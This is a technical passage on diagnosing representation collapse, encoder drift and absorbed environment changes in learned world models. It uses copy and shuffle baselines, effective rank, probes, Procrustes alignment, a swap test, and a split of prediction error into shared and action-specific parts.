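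The copy baseline reveals when a predictor has only learned to return its input. The usual penalties against collapse can't detect this because they act only on the encoder. The baseline also reveals the wallpaper encoder, for which copying makes no errors and the lift is 0/0. An undefined lift should therefore be treated as a warning sign.

But lift is a poor alarm. In the two-feature world of the door and the daylight, a latent with correlation r gives a copying error of 2(1 − r) and a best model error of 1 − r², so the lift is (1 − r)/2:

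| Stage | Model error | Copying error | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Door nearly random, predictor refitted | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Encoder switched to the daylight | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Lift is highest when the forecasts are worst, because the fault increases the error from copying even more than it increases the model's error. After the encoder absorbs the change, lift is twice its original value. Surazhsky and colleagues suggest a stricter baseline that copies the last latent but shrinks it towards the mean by the factor r. The best predictor in this example does exactly the same thing, so it has no advantage over the stricter baseline at any stage. They also note that an encoder can raise its lift by including something that changes quickly but is trivial to predict, such as a step counter or a copy of the action.

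Shuffling provides another baseline by pairing each forecast with the target from a different transition and measuring how much the error rises. The result depends on where the shuffled targets come from. With targets from other rooms, the wallpaper encoder's error rises from 0 to an average of 384, which makes the encoder look excellent. With targets from the same episode, the error stays at 0, which reveals the failure.

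Shuffling the actions tests whether a model's predictions depend on them. Min and colleagues did this for five model families on four tasks, and the one-step error rose in all 20 cases. The smallest rise was 34%, for DreamerV3 on PushT, while LeWorldModel's error on TwoRoom became about 230 times as large. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about what the actions do. Five model steps ahead on PushT, DreamerV3's predicted differences between action sequences had almost exactly the right overall size, but their cosine similarity with the true differences was only 0.33.

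### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions the latents use. Put the latents of the reference set in a matrix, one per row, and subtract their mean. If σ_1, …, σ_d are the matrix's singular values, which measure its spread along perpendicular directions, then

p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

The negated sum is the entropy of the p_i. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, which indicates dimensional collapse.

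Arbel and colleagues compute this measure from singular values, as above, while Dinh and Vo use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. For the same uneven latents, the eigenvalue version gives 1.003 instead of 1.18, so a monitor should use the same version throughout.

*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) notes that effective rank does not depend on overall scale. If all latents shrink to a hundredth of their size, their effective rank stays the same, so it has to be read alongside the variance. Dinh and Vo also track the average cosine similarity between latents. This average approaches 1 when the encoder maps every input close to one nonzero vector, even if the tiny remaining variation is spread over many directions.

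Effective rank can change even when the information in a latent does not. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) rescales two directions so that their variances go from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8. The effective rank, computed from the variances, rises from 1.38 to 1.96, although each latent can be converted exactly into the other. Latents with different information can also have the same effective rank. For example, the toy latents (lamp, picture) and (door, lamp) both have an effective rank of 2. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that effective rank counts every high-variance direction, including those with no useful signal.

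Training alone also changes the effective rank, so a small drop needs a baseline for comparison. *SADL* (2026) compares each run with a healthy run from the same random seed on the same fixed observations. It resamples the trajectories 10,000 times and records a drop only if the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two ranks lies entirely below 1.

### Probes for named quantities

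Whether the latent contains the door is a question that variance and rank can't answer. A probe for the door can. Its error needs a baseline as well:

relative probe error = error of the probe / error of a probe trained on shuffled labels

A value near 1 means the probe has found nothing useful. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes of this kind on three control tasks and held out whole episodes for testing, so that near-identical frames couldn't appear in both the training and test sets. Relative errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities.

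A prediction score can't replace a probe, as one control with LeWorldModel shows. The model received only one frame at a time of a cart with a pole, so its input didn't show how fast anything moved. The probe's relative error for velocity rose to about 130%, worse than the shuffled baseline, but the model's forecasts still explained 79% of the variance of its latents ten steps ahead.

Probes cover only the quantities that someone thought to name. If the corridor light happens to be on in every picture of the open door, a probe may detect the light instead of the door. A good probe can also detect a door that the latent encodes too faintly for prediction error to detect, so it is worth encoding pairs of pictures that differ only in the door and checking that the distance between their latents, D, is more than twice the predictor's usual error, r. A probe on the encoder also doesn't test the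 predictor. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the latent and added noise to the transitions, the probes stayed perfect while planning got worse.

Min and colleagues separated encoder errors from predictor errors by ranking 300 candidate plans twice. They first ranked the plans by the latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, then replaced the predicted outcome with the encoded actual outcome. For LeWorldModel on PushT, the rank correlation with physical error rose from 0.19 to 0.63, so much of the ordering was present in the encoder's latents but lost in the forecasts. On Cube, the correlation was 0.02 with predicted outcomes and 0.03 with actual ones, so better forecasts wouldn't have helped.

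When a probe fails after an encoder update, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to other coordinates. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both outcomes in language models. One training objective removed information, and newly trained probes lost accuracy along with the old ones. With ordinary continued training, the old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but the information was intact. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift) from the new latents to the old ones restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases tested. A monitor should therefore refit its probes on the re-encoded reference set before concluding that the encoder has lost the information.

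### Re-encoding the reference set

Let B hold the old encoder's latents for the reference set and A the new encoder's, one row per observation, each with its mean subtracted. The movement of the reference set is

movement = ‖A − B‖² / ‖B‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. This measures encoder drift directly, since the observations are the same both times. Caccia, Belilovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learned Continual Compression with Adaptive Quantization Modules*, measured what they called representation drift from the other end. They decoded old stored latents with the current decoder and compared the results with the original images, which works only for models with a decoder.

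Some of the movement may be a harmless rotation. To remove it:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition AᵀB = U S Vᵀ.
2. Set R = UVᵀ.
3. Recompute the movement as ‖AR − B‖² / ‖B‖².

*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) uses this formula to align the weights of successive tasks, where it is known as orthogonal Procrustes alignment. R is the best choice because

‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

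and the last trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values in S, which R = UVᵀ attains. (R may include a reflection, which is equally harmless.)

Two earlier examples show what the rotation adds. If the latent is a position on an open floor and training rotates it by 90 degrees, the movement is 2 before alignment and 0 after it. If the latent switches from encoding the door to encoding the daylight, the movement is 2 both before and after alignment, because the two features are independent and S is therefore zero.

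An encoder can lose important information even when its latents move little after alignment. Suppose a latent has 192 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the encoder replaces only the coordinate for the door with one for a picture on the wall. The movement after alignment is 2/192, or about 1%, but the distance D between open and shut doors falls to zero. The monitor should therefore also check D for the new encoder.

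Large movement remaining after rotation doesn't prove that the encoder has lost information either. In Dingeto's experiments, rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) found rotation more useful for a recommendation model retrained every month, where it aligned new versions with a fixed old one better than a general linear map did. This may be because that kind of model's training loss doesn't change under rotation. *ROSETTA* (2026) describes a harder case, in which two encoders process observations along a path and no single rotation aligns them because the right rotation depends on the position. When much movement remains, refitted probes are the better guide to what information the encoder has kept.

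The old latents must also stay fixed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) re-encodes a set of anchor observations at every training step and keeps a running average of their latents, with a memory of about 1,000 updates. This helps a controller keep up with a changing encoder, but for a monitor it has the same drawback as a target network.

### The swap test

The swap test runs different pairs of encoder and predictor on the same new transitions:

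1. Collect new transitions in which the agent tries the door, and split them by episode into a training half and a test half. Keep the test half out of the live model's training too.
2. Measure the error of the old encoder with the old predictor on the test half.
3. Keep the old encoder, retrain a copy of its predictor on the training half, and measure the error again.
4. Measure the error of the live encoder and predictor.
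5. Divide each error by the variance of that encoder's latents over the reference set.

In the two-feature world every variance is 1, so step 5 changes nothing:

| Case | Old encoder, old predictor | Old encoder, refitted predictor | Live pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door nearly random, encoder switched to daylight | 1.71 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Door swings to the opposite side, predictor relearned | 3.71 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
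| Nothing changed | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Door nearly random, but both encoders record only daylight | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the old pair's error of 1.71, against a baseline of 0.0975, shows that the transitions have changed. Refitting the predictor reduces the error to 0.99, the lowest that learning can achieve with the old features. The remaining drop to 0.19 comes from the change of encoder. In the second row, the refitted predictor does as well as the live pair, so relearning alone can explain the low error.

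Using the same transitions for every pair rules out the possibility that error fell only because the agent now avoids the door. But the refitted predictor needs enough data and training. Otherwise its error stays high, and a change it could have learned looks like one the encoder absorbed.

A high, high, low pattern can also have a harmless cause. If the camera becomes blurred, the old encoder may no longer detect the door, while the live encoder has learned to detect it in blurred pictures. A probe for the door, refitted on blurred pictures, would then work with the live encoder, but it would fail after a real absorption.

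The fourth combination pairs the new encoder with the old predictor, and its error can't be interpreted until the two share coordinates. After the encoder switches to daylight, the old predictor multiplies the daylight feature by 0.95 instead of the ideal 0.90, and the error is 1 + 0.9025 − 1.71 = 0.1925. That is almost as low as the live pair's 0.19, although the old predictor was trained on a door feature and never on daylight. On the open floor, by contrast, a harmless 90-degree rotation of the coordinates gives an error of 2 in an unchanged world.

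Researchers who connect one agent's encoder to another agent's controller face the same problem. *R3L* (2024) projects the encoders into a shared latent space, and *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) estimates a direct map from one space to the other. For the swap test, the map is the R from the reference set. A new latent z, written as a row, becomes

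(z − μ_new)R + μ_old

before it goes into the old predictor, and the target gets the same treatment. On the open floor this brings the error back to 0. For the door and the daylight, no rotation brings the latents together, so the fourth combination is not worth running.

### Shared and action-specific error

All the tests so far add up the error over whichever actions the agent happened to take. Min and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, instead tried many candidate action sequences from one state. Let p_j be the predicted latent outcome of sequence j and z_j the encoded actual outcome, so that the error is e_j = p_j − z_j. With K sequences and a mean error of ē,

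(1/K) Σ_j ‖e_j‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ_j ‖e_j − ē‖²

The first term on the right is the error all candidates share, and the second is the error specific to each action sequence. The split is exact because the deviations e_j − ē sum to zero, which removes the cross term.

The study tested four model families on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates per state. Shared error was larger than action-specific error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. The study then used the actual outcomes to correct one type of error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the action-specific error left more total error than correcting only the shared error, but the model ranked the candidates more accurately and its top 30 came physically closer to the goal.

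The contrast was extreme for DINO-WM on Reacher in an earlier sample of 64 starts. Correcting the shared part removed 92% of the squared error but raised the rank correlation with physical error only from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the action-specific part removed less than 8% of the squared error but raised the correlation to 0.836.

This can happen when the planner scores candidates by squared distance to the goal. Removing a shared error ē then changes the difference between the scores of candidates i and j by 2ē·(p_i − p_j). If ē is perpendicular to the differences between the candidates, removing it leaves their order unchanged, however large ē is. But when Min and colleagues measured this alignment, it didn't distinguish the six combinations from the other ten, so the reason for the pattern is still unknown.

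Shared error still matters despite this result. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, the agent carried out the average of the best-ranked plans, and correcting the shared part worked better than correcting the action-specific part on PushT and Reacher. Niu and colleagues likewise recovered most of AdaJEPA's planning gain with a shared shift. The comparison was also uneven, since the shared correction supplies one true vector per state and the action-specific correction supplies 300. The proportions of shared and action-specific error also depend on the candidate sequences. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a planner's search. With four sequences per state, chosen differently, action-specific error was the larger part in 15 of 16 combinations.

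The size of a single error total doesn't determine how much harm the error does, and a lower total doesn't mean that both its shared and action-specific parts are lower. Min and colleagues fine-tuned LeWorldModel on PushT with two losses, in three training runs each. One loss was the plain squared error, and the other added a term for the direction of the actions' effects. With the added term, the total error 20 steps ahead was 0.041 lower on average. The shared part was 0.046 lower, but the action-specific part was 0.005 higher. This was the only clear case among 40 comparisons, so it may be uncommon.

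The study was about planning. Its environments never changed and it measured no alarms, so it didn't test change detection, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor. In the earlier example of opening the broken door or waiting, the average squared error was 4.5, half of it shared and half action-specific. A knock to the camera that shifted every outcome by 2.12 would also give 4.5, all of it shared. A monitor that records only the average squared error therefore can't distinguish a fault in the door from a fault in the camera.

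### From results to a diagnosis

In the table below, "old" means the snapshot and "live" means the agent's current model. The last column gives the three swap-test errors, in the order used above, relative to the old baseline.

| Diagnosis | Variance and effective rank | Refitted door probe | Reference set | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or dimensional collapse since the snapshot | one or both fall | usually fails on live encoder | moves, and alignment doesn't undo it | live raw error very low, normalized error often not |
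| Selective collapse from the start | normal | fails on both encoders | may not move | low, low, low, even if the door breaks |
| Absorbed change | normal | works on old encoder, fails on live | moves, and alignment doesn't undo it | high, high, low |
| Predictor relearning | normal | works on both | hardly moves | high, low, low |
| Harmless rotation | normal | works on both | moves, but alignment undoes it | low, low, low |
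| No change | normal | works on both | hardly moves | low, low, low |

Selective collapse and no change differ only in the probe column, so without probes, researchers can't tell a working door from one the encoder never represented.

The swap test can also mislead about absorption. If the door starts swinging to the opposite side and the encoder switches to encoding the daylight before the predictor has relearned, the three errors are 3.71, 0.0975 and 0.19. These errors look like relearning, but the probe fails on the live encoder. Real cases can also combine several rows, for example when an encoder rotates and stops encoding the door at the same time.

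None of these measures has a natural threshold, because continued training moves most of them even in an unchanged world. A fair evaluation therefore needs a control run in which the agent keeps training for just as long in an unchanged world, with the same starting weights, learning rate and amount of data. Repeating this run with several random seeds shows how far the reference set's encodings normally move and how much the effective rank normally varies, and any alarm during these runs counts as a false alarm.

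The second control is a known change made at a known time, such as disabling a simulated door after 10,000 steps. It shows whether the tests can detect a fault, and weaker versions of the fault show which changes are too small for them to detect. Repainting a door that still opens is also useful, since a fault monitor should not respond to it. Both controls work best with a live and a frozen encoder side by side, since absorption appears as a difference between the two.
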